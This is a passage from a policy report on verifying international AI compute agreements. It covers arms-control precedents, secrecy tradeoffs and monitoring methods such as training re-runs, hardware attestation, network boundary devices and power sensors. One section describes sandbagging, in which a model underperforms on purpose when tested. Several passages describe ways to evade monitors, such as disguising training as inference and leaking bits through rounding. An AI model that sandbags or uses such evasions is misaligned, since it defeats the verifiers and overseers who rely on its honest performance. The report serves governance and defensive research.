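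They name three things that should widen the range of possible agreements. A third party could do the monitoring and report only whether a state was complying, provided both sides trusted the third party and no spies got into it. Better satellites and sensors could make inspections unnecessary. Open societies should also find it easier to reach agreements with each other.

The evidence that better sensors help arms control is mixed. American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but limited launchers in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman credit improved satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point to a change in how the Soviet Union based its missiles. In the early 1960s it launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads. It later moved the missiles into silos, and American analysts could easily tell the two apart.

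The theory is also difficult to refute, because it is hard to measure how severe a tradeoff was without looking at whether the talks succeeded. Earlier scholars mostly blamed domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because the tradeoff rules out inspections strict enough to satisfy them. In a later book, though, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that leadership changes and unrest help explain when rivals accept strict verification.

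### Inspections in practice

Inspectors in Iraq needed evidence from the same places that held secrets vital to Saddam Hussein's personal security. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The office responsible for hiding them also ran Saddam's personal security, and the palaces where he lived were big enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was supporting plots against the regime, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces or the security office.

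American analysts took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes how inspectors largely disarmed Iraq over the years without convincing anyone outside the country. The suspicion had some basis. Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, and it meant to resume its work once sanctions ended.

The Iraq case supports the point that a verifier cannot tell from a refusal which secret the host is protecting. Coe and Vaynman make a broader claim, that without the tradeoff Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. This goes further than the evidence, because inspectors who returned in late 2002 did get into palaces, and the United States invaded anyway.

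American and Soviet negotiators worked around the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either.

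From 1986 the United States asked for much less. Inspectors would watch one missile factory, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device from the same treaty, a detector that could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by the neutrons they gave off. The two missiles looked identical from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads, and with the detector nobody had to open a missile to see which it was.

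The INF Treaty depended on political decisions as well as equipment. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had resisted inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, which embarrassed the army but did not weaken the country. Both sides accepted that some cheating might go unnoticed. They also limited what inspectors could learn by setting an end date for inspections, which stopped in 2001. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, neither side had treaty inspectors who could investigate.

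The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers sites that differ far more than missiles do. It therefore uses managed access, a set of inspection rules that let the host protect unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and allow samples to be tested only for listed chemicals. It can also limit how many rooms inspectors enter, with the inspectors choosing the rooms at random. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons.

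Vaynman and Volpe note that the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets. Armed forces had less to lose, because their chemical weapons work was specialised and had few links to the rest of the military. Inspectors have often used managed access in industry. But no member requested a challenge inspection, which follows an accusation, in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how the rules would work at a military site whose owner was determined to cheat. The rules would also need to change for AI, because an inspector can test a covered chemical reactor by taking a sample from the pipe, but covering a server in a data centre may hide the evidence itself.

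The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol to strengthen it, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other members that the draft would put national security and business secrets at risk. For example, a factory's capacity could reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment could reveal why it was efficient. He argued that companies would have to use the draft's protections so often that they might look guilty, and that inspectors might still work out their secrets.

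Mahley also argued that the draft would not catch anyone. Chemical weapons need ingredients that a limited number of recognisable plants produce, but almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not provide useful, accurate or complete information.

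Coe and Vaynman assume that enough access can always expose cheating. Mahley thought that no amount would, and if he was right, biology has a worse problem than the tradeoff. But Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the rejection a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. James Leonard, a former American ambassador who testified to Congress alongside Mahley that month, accepted that the draft was imperfect but thought it would make the country safer (recorded in Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). A government that dislikes an agreement has an incentive to call it unverifiable, and the United States also had the largest declared biodefence programme to protect.

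Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, infer from such cases that the amount of transparency states will accept in an AI agreement probably depends on how dangerous they think AI is. That would help explain why the nuclear powers accepted nuclear inspections but refused similar ones for biology.

### What is secret in AI

AI verification could expose several kinds of secret, and a verifier may have a legitimate use for each of them.

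| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Why a verifier might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without paying to train it, and strip out its safeguards | To test the model, or to confirm that the declared training produced it |
| Algorithms | Train better models on the same chips | To recognise prohibited training or research |
| Users' data | Read private conversations and company documents | To tell an ordinary service from disguised training |
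| Military workloads | Work out how the armed forces use AI, or notice preparations for an operation | To check that secret work stays within the limits |
| Location of chips | Attack or sabotage them | To count them and compare the total with the declaration |

Some of these secrets would be very easy to steal. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1's 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a playing card. A new training method may be short enough to memorize.

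Inspectors would normally start with the location of chips, but states may want to keep that secret. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that depend on AI chips to resist revealing all the chips' locations to a rival. Fujimoto and Benz discuss Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence proposed by some strategists in which states sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems about to achieve dominance. A state that expects such an attack has good reason to hide its data centres, even if it is complying with an agreement.

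A country may also want to keep its weaknesses secret. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it did not want France to doubt its promise of help against Germany. A country short of chips might object to an accurate count for the same reason.

A national regulator can hold secrets like these because the law binds the people who read them. An American federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year. The regulator's government also has little to gain from harming its own industry.

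A rival's inspector goes home to a government that would welcome a leak. The host's courts cannot reach the inspector there, and arms control treaties usually grant inspectors immunity from prosecution. The host can expel an inspector or retaliate against the other side's inspectors, but it cannot get the secret back. Staff of an international body fall in between, since their employer can punish them but their home country may still recruit them. Domestic regulation of a foreign company is also an intermediate case, since a Chinese developer that files its secrets with an American agency has some of the same worries as a state.

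How much a leak matters depends on whether it exposes a trade secret or a state secret. A trade secret is worth money because competitors don't have it, so compensation could in principle make up for its loss, but money can't restore a state's security once an enemy knows how to attack it. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about protecting their armed forces, then about economic power. The two kinds of secret are hard to separate in frontier AI, because a company may sell the same model to the public and to a defence ministry.

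States also differ in what they have to lose. During the biological weapons talks, one delegation wanted to delete the draft's references to commercial secrets because they concerned "only a few advanced countries". In AI, those countries would include the United States and China, and an agreement without them would achieve little. Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic, because methods that satisfied an intelligence agency could probably also protect companies and individuals.

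### Is AI a hard case?

Vaynman and Volpe sort weapons technologies by distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a closer look exposes more secrets when the technology is highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies and found that agreements largely followed the pattern.

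| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements, and none with working verification |

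Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone" and expect AI to end up there. Military and civilian AI may differ only in their code, and both will be part of so many other systems that states will not want to show that code to anyone. They therefore think efforts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, and accept that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

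This is a serious warning, but AI was not one of the 24 cases. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, as much of AI does, partly because states had little reason to limit them. The dead zone finding is also based on just five technologies.

A compute threshold could avoid part of the problem by applying to both civilian and military training, because a verifier would need to know only how much computation went into a model, not what it was for. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could have made hidden armoured forces easier to detect between the wars by banning all motor vehicles. The loss to the civilian economy would have been far too large. A limit on the biggest training runs would cost much less, although a low one could still be expensive. The verifier would still have to distinguish training from inference on the same chips.

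Integration is also partly a choice. Nuclear inspections are tolerable because nuclear plants are separate from most of what a state wants to hide. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their industry's nuclear technology, but they raised no wider security fears and saw a benefit in showing that they were not building a bomb. Governments could similarly put large AI training centres well away from military sites. Harack and colleagues list this among their best practices. Such separation would do little for military AI itself, which has to run where the armed forces need it.

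### Ways to reveal less

Harack and colleagues argue that a mechanism that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might avoid the tradeoff altogether. The INF detector came close to being such a mechanism. For AI, a device might report once a month whether any training run at a site had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Two hundred sites would then send out 200 yes-or-no answers a month, or 200 bits. If the channel really carried only these answers, it could not leak a model like Llama 3.1, whose weights contain about 6.5 trillion bits.

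Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that nothing comparable can detect an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance. Physical measurements work for checking computing operations and electricity use, but not yet for checking a model's safety.

Delayed disclosure would help with secrets that lose their value over time. A state could hand over a cryptographic commitment to its training records now and open the records two years later, when its algorithms were no longer new. But the verifier might learn of a violation two years late, and a data centre's location would still be just as useful to an attacker.

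Hardware could also report on its own use without revealing where it is. Harack and colleagues describe combining strict local monitoring with concealment of the site, so that a verifier could follow what the chips were doing but not target them. The host would have to disguise the network connection, because response times can reveal roughly how far away the chips are. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of a request must come from less than about 1,000 kilometres away. The host could delay its replies to make the chips seem more distant. It is harder to rule out undeclared chips running beside the monitored ones, because each chip can report only on its own use and the verifier cannot visit the building.

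All of these methods need a device that both sides trust. If the host builds it, the verifier may suspect that it reports whatever the host wants. If the verifier builds it, the host may suspect that it sends out more than the agreed answer. The two sides could build it together, or use confidential computing or a neutral data centre, but they would still have to examine the hardware. A neutron detector is simple enough for both sides to check part by part, but an H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, which is too many to check that way.

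## Checking what declared data centres are computing

Nobody can check an H100 transistor by transistor, so a verifier has to start with things that people and simpler devices can check. Suppose a state has declared a site with 50,000 H100s and promised that no training run there will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. The verifier wants to know whether the site holds those chips and no others, and what they have been computing. Inspectors could verify the number of chips with today's methods, but most ways of checking the computations are still designs or laboratory experiments.

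### What inspectors can do now

MIRI's *Summary* of the survey by Scher and Thiergart describes inspections that could begin almost immediately if states allowed them. Inspectors would count the chips, examine them for tampering and audit the site's security. They would also set up cameras, because the count goes out of date as soon as they leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data centres already have security cameras, and that the IAEA uses cameras that reveal tampering. It also suggests copying the IAEA's practice of visiting a site during construction to check for hidden rooms.

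*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how to inspect a single chip. The inspector reads the serial number to confirm that this is the chip the verifier asked for and that the owner has not sold it. The inspector then copies the chip's activity log, if it keeps one, and looks for damage that suggests tampering. A state that does not want foreigners in the building could remove the storage drives from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site.

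Counting chips does not show what they are computing, but the wiring between them can limit what they can be used for. During a large training run, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas a chatbot's answer is only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones leading out of it. For Llama 3.1, one full exchange of updates is about as large as the weights, 810 gigabytes, while an answer of 1,000 tokens takes a few kilobytes. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and existing equipment would need only minor changes.

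A limit on connections suits sites that only serve users, because elsewhere it would also block large training runs that the agreement allows. A group of 128 H100s could still train a small model, but at 40 per cent of peak speed it would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit will become less effective as developers find ways to train with fewer exchanges between distant chips.

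### One training run, from declaration to verdict

At a site that does train large models, the verifier needs evidence about the training itself. In 2023, Shavit proposed checking a random sample of the training, and both Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart build on this idea. Shavit adapted it from "proof of learning", a method that lets developers show that they trained a model rather than stole it. The method relies on training being nearly repeatable. The same starting weights, data and settings produce almost the same result, and it is hard to invent a false history that leads to the same weights.

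The check also relies on cryptographic commitments, which are usually made with a hash function. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash.

Suppose a developer at the declared site plans a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in 100,000 steps. A full check might go like this:

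1. The developer declares the run and commits to its code, its settings, its training data in order, and the random seed that generates the starting weights. The verifier receives only the hashes.
2. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model every 20 steps and commits to each copy. This divides the run into 5,000 segments. At random moments, software built into each chip also records a hash of the part of the model in that chip's memory.
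3. Inspectors collect the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to show which declared run each one came from.
4. The verifier picks segments at random. The developer brings the real code, data and saved copies for those segments into a neutral data centre.
5. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments. They load the copy from the start of a segment, repeat the 20 steps and compare the result with the next saved copy.
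6. The same computers add up the FLOP and run any other tests that the agreement requires. Only a verdict leaves the building.

The hashes from the chips link the developer's records to the run the chips performed. Without them, a developer could submit an accurate record of a different, harmless run. The random seed prevents a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones, because weights that had already been trained would not match the starting weights generated from the seed.

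Committing to the training data in advance makes a false record harder to construct, because the developer must choose the data before knowing what the chips will log. Shavit admits it is not obvious how to extend this to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data as it trains. This gap matters more now that reinforcement learning uses so much compute.

The neutral data centre has to satisfy both sides. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and operates the chips, so it can rely on the result. The host controls everything that leaves the centre. It supervises the operators, makes sure they don't take out any storage devices, and may enclose the room in metal to block radio signals. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties build, maintain and secure the centre together, with neither able to see the data inside. No states have built such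 a centre.

### How many samples are enough

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs n segments, the chance that at least one of them is false is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f of the segments are false, the probability that n random samples are all genuine is (1 − f)ⁿ. When 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 samples will include at least one false segment about 95 per cent of the time.

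| Share of segments that are false | 100 samples | 300 samples | 3,200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 63% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 per cent | 10% | 26% | 96% |
| 0.01 per cent | 1% | 3% | 27% |

The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the record, so 300 samples work as well for a million segments as for 5,000. A developer who wanted to disguise a run of 10²⁶ FLOP as one of 8 × 10²⁴ would have to falsify most of the record, and a few dozen samples would probably expose it. Small fractions matter more at a site that serves users around the clock, where a steady 0.1 per cent of the work of 50,000 chips equals the full output of 50 chips.

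In the example, the neutral data centre would have to repeat 300 of the 5,000 segments, or 6 per cent of the original computation. Shorter segments would reduce this share, but the developer would have to store more copies of the model, each of which can take up terabytes. Shavit writes that developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more easily than one of 20 per cent.

The formula assumes that the choice of segments is random. If the host could predict the choice, the host would falsify only the segments that nobody was going to check. If the verifier could choose freely, it might ask for the segments containing the most valuable secrets. The two sides can avoid both problems by each committing to a number, then revealing the numbers and combining them to select the segments. Neither can steer the result, because each has to commit before seeing the other's number.

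It also assumes that the log is complete, since the verifier cannot sample a segment that was never logged. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend compute accounting, in which the verifier compares the declared work with what the chips could have done. In 30 days, 50,000 chips provide 36 million chip-hours. If the log accounts for 34 million of them, the remaining two million could perform about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed. That is too little to break a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but nearly three times the limit of 10²⁴ that MIRI's researchers propose.

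The third assumption, that re-running gives reliable answers, is the weakest. Chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. These differences grow over many steps, so an honest re-run does not match exactly, and the verifier has to accept results that are close enough. A generous tolerance leaves room for cheating. If the test recognises only half of the false segments it examines, the 95 per cent in the example falls to 78. A stricter tolerance produces false alarms. If the test wrongly rejects 1 per cent of genuine segments, an honest state will fail about three of its 300 checks.

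Other researchers have already defeated the original proof-of-learning method with false training histories. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, who knows the true history and may spend more on the forgery than on the training run. Shavit left the search for a provably secure method to future work. However, the developer must commit to its records before learning which tests the verifier will run, which gives the verifier an advantage. The IAEA similarly keeps some of its methods secret.

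The number of chips that inspectors must examine depends on how many exist and how large a training run the verifier wants to catch. Shavit assumed a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would then need to examine roughly 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

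The number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the number of chips and falls as the target run gets larger. For ten million H100s, Shavit's figures give about 77,000 inspections a year for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and 2.4 million for a run the size of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. These figures hold only if every chip keeps the necessary log, and when Shavit wrote, many chips already in use lacked the security features to do so.

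### Two ways to make the records trustworthy

The host has unlimited physical access to its own chips, and security engineers generally accept that someone with such access can defeat a chip's protections. Harack and colleagues propose two ways to produce commitments that a rival could still believe. Both need a neutral data centre, joint inspection of the hardware, continuous monitoring and very strong security.

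One route uses confidential computing, which some leading AI chips already support. The two sides examine a program in advance and supply their data in encrypted form. The chip then runs only that program, keeps the data hidden from everyone, and signs the result with a secret key to show which program produced it. A verifier could use this to run secret tests on a secret model. The UK's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations in a similar small pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

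The main advantage of confidential computing is that the chips already exist, so states could introduce it quickly. But anyone who extracted the secret key could forge results. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop defeated a security component made by Intel. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) adds that users of this technology have to trust the chip's vendor, which is awkward for the United States and China because each would have to trust chips designed by the other's companies.

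The other route is to verify through devices on the network cables. These would commit to all the traffic passing through them, and inspectors would make sure that data could not travel any other way. The devices need not be as fast as AI chips, so older factories could make them, and both sides could watch the production. Harack and colleagues think such off-chip devices could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, but say the difficulty, cost and time of deploying them at scale are still largely unknown.

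Harack and colleagues are much more doubtful about adding new verification features to AI chips. Companies like Nvidia and Huawei might have to take part, and the supply chain runs through several countries and depends on closely guarded designs. Proving that a new feature had no secret second purpose would be very hard, because the known ways of examining a finished chip completely destroy the chip. Even after a successful design, the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of those in use.

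The strongest case for on-chip features is that they can show exactly which code and data a chip used, while inspectors using external devices have to infer it. They can also be small. Ansari describes a proposal for security blocks that count down a permitted amount of computation, ten thousand of which would occupy less than 1 per cent of an H100. Ansari also argues that such hardware does not have to be impossible to break into, as long as inspectors can see afterwards that someone has done so. IAEA seals work on the same principle. This makes the security requirement easier to meet, but it does not solve the problem of hidden purposes.

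A compromise is to attach a separate monitoring processor to existing chips, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. The processor's designers would not have to sacrifice security for speed, as AI chip makers do, but both sides would still have to trust the processor.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which are purely mathematical and keep the data secret, would remove the need to trust hardware, but they require a great deal of computation. In 2023, Shavit judged such methods unworkable for large training runs, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* still treats the computation required as the main problem. It says that re-running saved segments takes little computation but offers only statistical assurance.

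### Recording everything at the boundary

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) sets out a detailed version of the network route. A device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would record hashes of all the data going in and out. The verifier would later pick some of the hashes, and the host would have to produce the matching data and show that its declared work accounted for that data.

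Since neither side would trust a processor from the other, Cankaya and colleagues use optical splitters, passive pieces of glass that divide a beam of light into two identical copies. The verifier's processor calculates the hashes, and a splitter gives the host a copy of everything that processor sends out. The host can calculate the same hashes and confirm that the processor sent nothing else.

A similar arrangement protects the verifier. Before data leaves the building, a filter takes the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message and replaces them with random numbers that the two sides generate together. It also sends the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a message. Both sides can watch what enters and leaves the filter, so each relies only on its own processors and on the physical properties of glass.

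This design removes one of the hardest problems in the field, but it covers only what crosses the boundary. The host could still secretly train a model inside, although the results would be hard to get out. It might also use a secret model in the building to answer a question and leak an answer of only a few words. Cankaya and colleagues accept that they cannot block every tiny leak, and say other methods would have to check how the chips' time is used. Their design also requires inspectors to make sure that no other cable or radio link leaves the building.

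The largest leak they identify comes from the same rounding differences that make re-running unreliable. Because a verifier has to tolerate small deviations in a model's answers, the answers could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could in theory leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the host controls every answer.

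Better engineering may close this gap. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that models can give bit-for-bit identical answers when the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests are the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this in one of its largest models, apparently with little loss of speed. But an exact re-run needs the same type of chip as the host's, and the verifier may suspect that this chip contains hidden functions. The verifier could imitate the chip in software on hardware it trusts, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the computing overhead at around 10,000 times.

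Nobody has built the boundary device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 million bits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Comparable filters already run at the cable's speed, and the researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Six layers

Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose using several layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms that could in principle verify an agreement on its own. Together, the mechanisms in a layer have to show that declared models came from the declared training and meet the rules, that known data centres did no other work, and that there are no hidden data centres. The analysis covers uses of thousands of chips over several months and draws on 18 interviews with experts.

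| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most precise record of code and data | Current features are probably breakable, and fixing them may mean replacing the chips |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips, to compare with the declaration | The strongest versions require a redesign of equipment next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | An independent check on whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Imprecise, and needs trusted computers for re-running |
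| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report any kind of violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers can expose a false story | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Works without the host's cooperation | Other states find the evidence hard to check |

The three layers that depend on people are closest to being ready. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and Meta listed 529 for Llama 3. These layers also protect the technical ones, because a state that wanted to tamper with chips or sensors would need people to do it. But a government can restrict a secret project to a few people it watches closely, and as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know about the project.

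Stacking layers of verification works best when the layers fail independently. If three layers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation, all three will miss it 2.7 per cent of the time if their failures are independent, but up to 30 per cent of the time if they share a weakness. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which is fair for chips and whistleblowers. Network taps and power meters are more likely to fail together, since both may rely on the same trusted computers to analyse what they record.

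### What a power meter can show

Analogue sensors are the layer with the most new experimental evidence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They took five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Software trained on these recordings could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

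Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time, but the hardest only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

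A classifier like this may fail against a disguise that nobody has anticipated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different approach on the same type of chip. The verifier records the host's declared work, and the monitor then raises an alarm at anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of cheating. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary inference, after a median of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

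The weak point of Kimpson's method is the reference recording. If the recording omits some of the declared work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, so the verifier knows that something is wrong. But if the operator corrupts the recording by training a model while it is being made, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. The verifier can test the monitor on known training work, but this does not expose every kind of corruption. The verifier would therefore need firm control of the chips while making the recording.

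Both experiments used one chip, and Kimpson's model was tiny by commercial standards. A real verifier might only be able to meter the whole building's power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) used a mathematical model and found that such a meter could detect training in which all the chips work in step, and that hiding from it would be expensive. But the meter detects training by its regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm would also be flagged.

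Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place. The power P that a chip draws is roughly

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes and P₀ is the power the chip uses for everything else. The verifier reads P and wants to know F. But r varies with the precision of the numbers, the values in them and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The same reading could mean a few expensive operations or many cheap ones.

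Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work power readings could not rule out on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's maximum output at the declared precision. The ratio can exceed one because chips run faster at lower precision. It fell to 0.059 when the operator faced more restrictions and the verifier could re-run the declared work under known conditions.

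Even that much smaller figure leaves room for a violation. If it also held for the 50,000 H100s at the declared site, the hidden share could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 39 days and 10²⁴ in about four. A cheat might be able to hide less than this, because Kimpson and colleagues calculated an upper bound. Still, a power meter would be most useful for showing inspectors where to look, and they would rely mainly on the records and the re-running to account for the computation.

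### Models that underperform on purpose

An agreement might limit what models can do as well as how much compute goes into them. A verifier would then have to test a model inside the neutral data centre or with confidential computing. Commitments can show that the tested model is the one the site trained, so a host could not substitute a weaker one, but they cannot show that the model performed as well as it could.

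A model is sandbagging when it deliberately performs worse than it could. The developer may have trained it to fail certain tests, or the model may recognise a test and underperform without anyone having intended it. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models.

Unlike an ordinary evaluator, a verifier with access to the whole training record could test earlier copies of the model and search the data for examples that teach it to fail tests. Shavit suggests that the tests could also include some further training on a particular task. If a little extra training brought out a strong ability, the model probably had most of it already. Failing to bring out the ability would be much weaker evidence that the model lacked it, because the extra training might have been inadequate.

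The results also need a judge, and Baker and colleagues consider fixed test programs, human auditors and AI auditors. Fixed programs reveal the least but cannot follow up a suspicious result. Human auditors can, but they remember what they see. An AI auditor could also follow up, and the two sides could erase its memory afterwards. However, both sides would have to trust the same AI system, which again raises the question of how to evaluate an AI system.

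### What exists and what it would cost

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to use. The ones a treaty would need most, such as counters inside chips and cryptographic proof of training, were the least mature.

| Method | What exists | Estimates of time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras | Ready for use, given access | Could start almost immediately |
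| Confidential computing | On sale, with a small pilot in AI evaluation | Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million insecure chips at about $120 billion |
| Power probes on chips | Laboratory tests on single chips | Close monitoring may take one sensor per chip, so millions in all |
| Re-running training segments | Research methods, some of which other researchers have fooled | No reliable estimate |
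| Boundary device | Design and software simulation | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration |
| Monitoring processor attached to a chip | Designs | Under two years to design and test, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| New counters inside chips | No working prototype | 18 months to four years of development, then four more years to spread, in figures that Ansari cites |
| Neutral data centre | Proposals | No reliable estimate |

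The estimates come mostly from people who want these systems to exist, and they cover engineering but not negotiation. The few months estimated for building one boundary device do not include installing it in every large data centre in two rival countries. Skilled attackers would also expose faults that the designers had missed, so Baker and colleagues recommend that intelligence agencies or entrants in public competitions try to break each system before states rely on it.

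Spending has been small so far. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on attached monitoring processors and related devices. In 2025, funders announced a further $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms, only some of which concern verification. Even if the 2025 funding reaches $10 million, the $120 billion cost of replacing chips is more than 8,000 times the two sums combined. This is a strong argument for spending more on devices that work with chips already installed.

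Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often make up for missing technology. Without trusted devices, inspectors would have to spend more time in the building and see more of the host's code and records. States that wanted an agreement within a year would therefore have to accept more intrusive checks than states that had spent several years preparing.

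## Looking for undeclared chips and prohibited research

Inspecting a declared data centre, however intrusively, reveals nothing about chips kept elsewhere. A government that meant to cheat would probably avoid the monitored sites, so verifiers also have to find what it didn't declare.

### Counting instead of searching

It is much easier to prove that something exists than that it doesn't. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as it can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. No demonstration can prove that a state lacks a capability. A state can also give a believable account of what a known research team does, but it can't easily show that no secret team exists. To be sure, a verifier would have to look everywhere such a team might work.

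Counting gets round part of this problem. Large training runs need chips, and a country has a limited number of them. If T is the total number of chips in the country and A is the number that inspectors have accounted for, the number that could be hidden is

H = T − A

Every chip that inspectors account for lowers H, even if nobody searches any suspicious buildings. An honest state can also address suspicion by helping to account for more chips.

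The weak point is the estimate of T, the total number of chips. Suppose a verifier believes that a country has 2 million chips and has itself accounted for 1.95 million of them, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. If the true total is 5 per cent higher, 150,000 are missing. Harack and colleagues warn that secret chip production would make any count of known chips misleading. They add that a country has limited money and engineers, so the more it invests in known factories, the less it has for secret ones.

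### Which part of the problem fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any hardware with enough capacity to violate an agreement must be under control. They divide this into three problems: stopping monitored chips from being misused, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They then examine how each problem changes as the compute threshold falls and a violation takes fewer chips.

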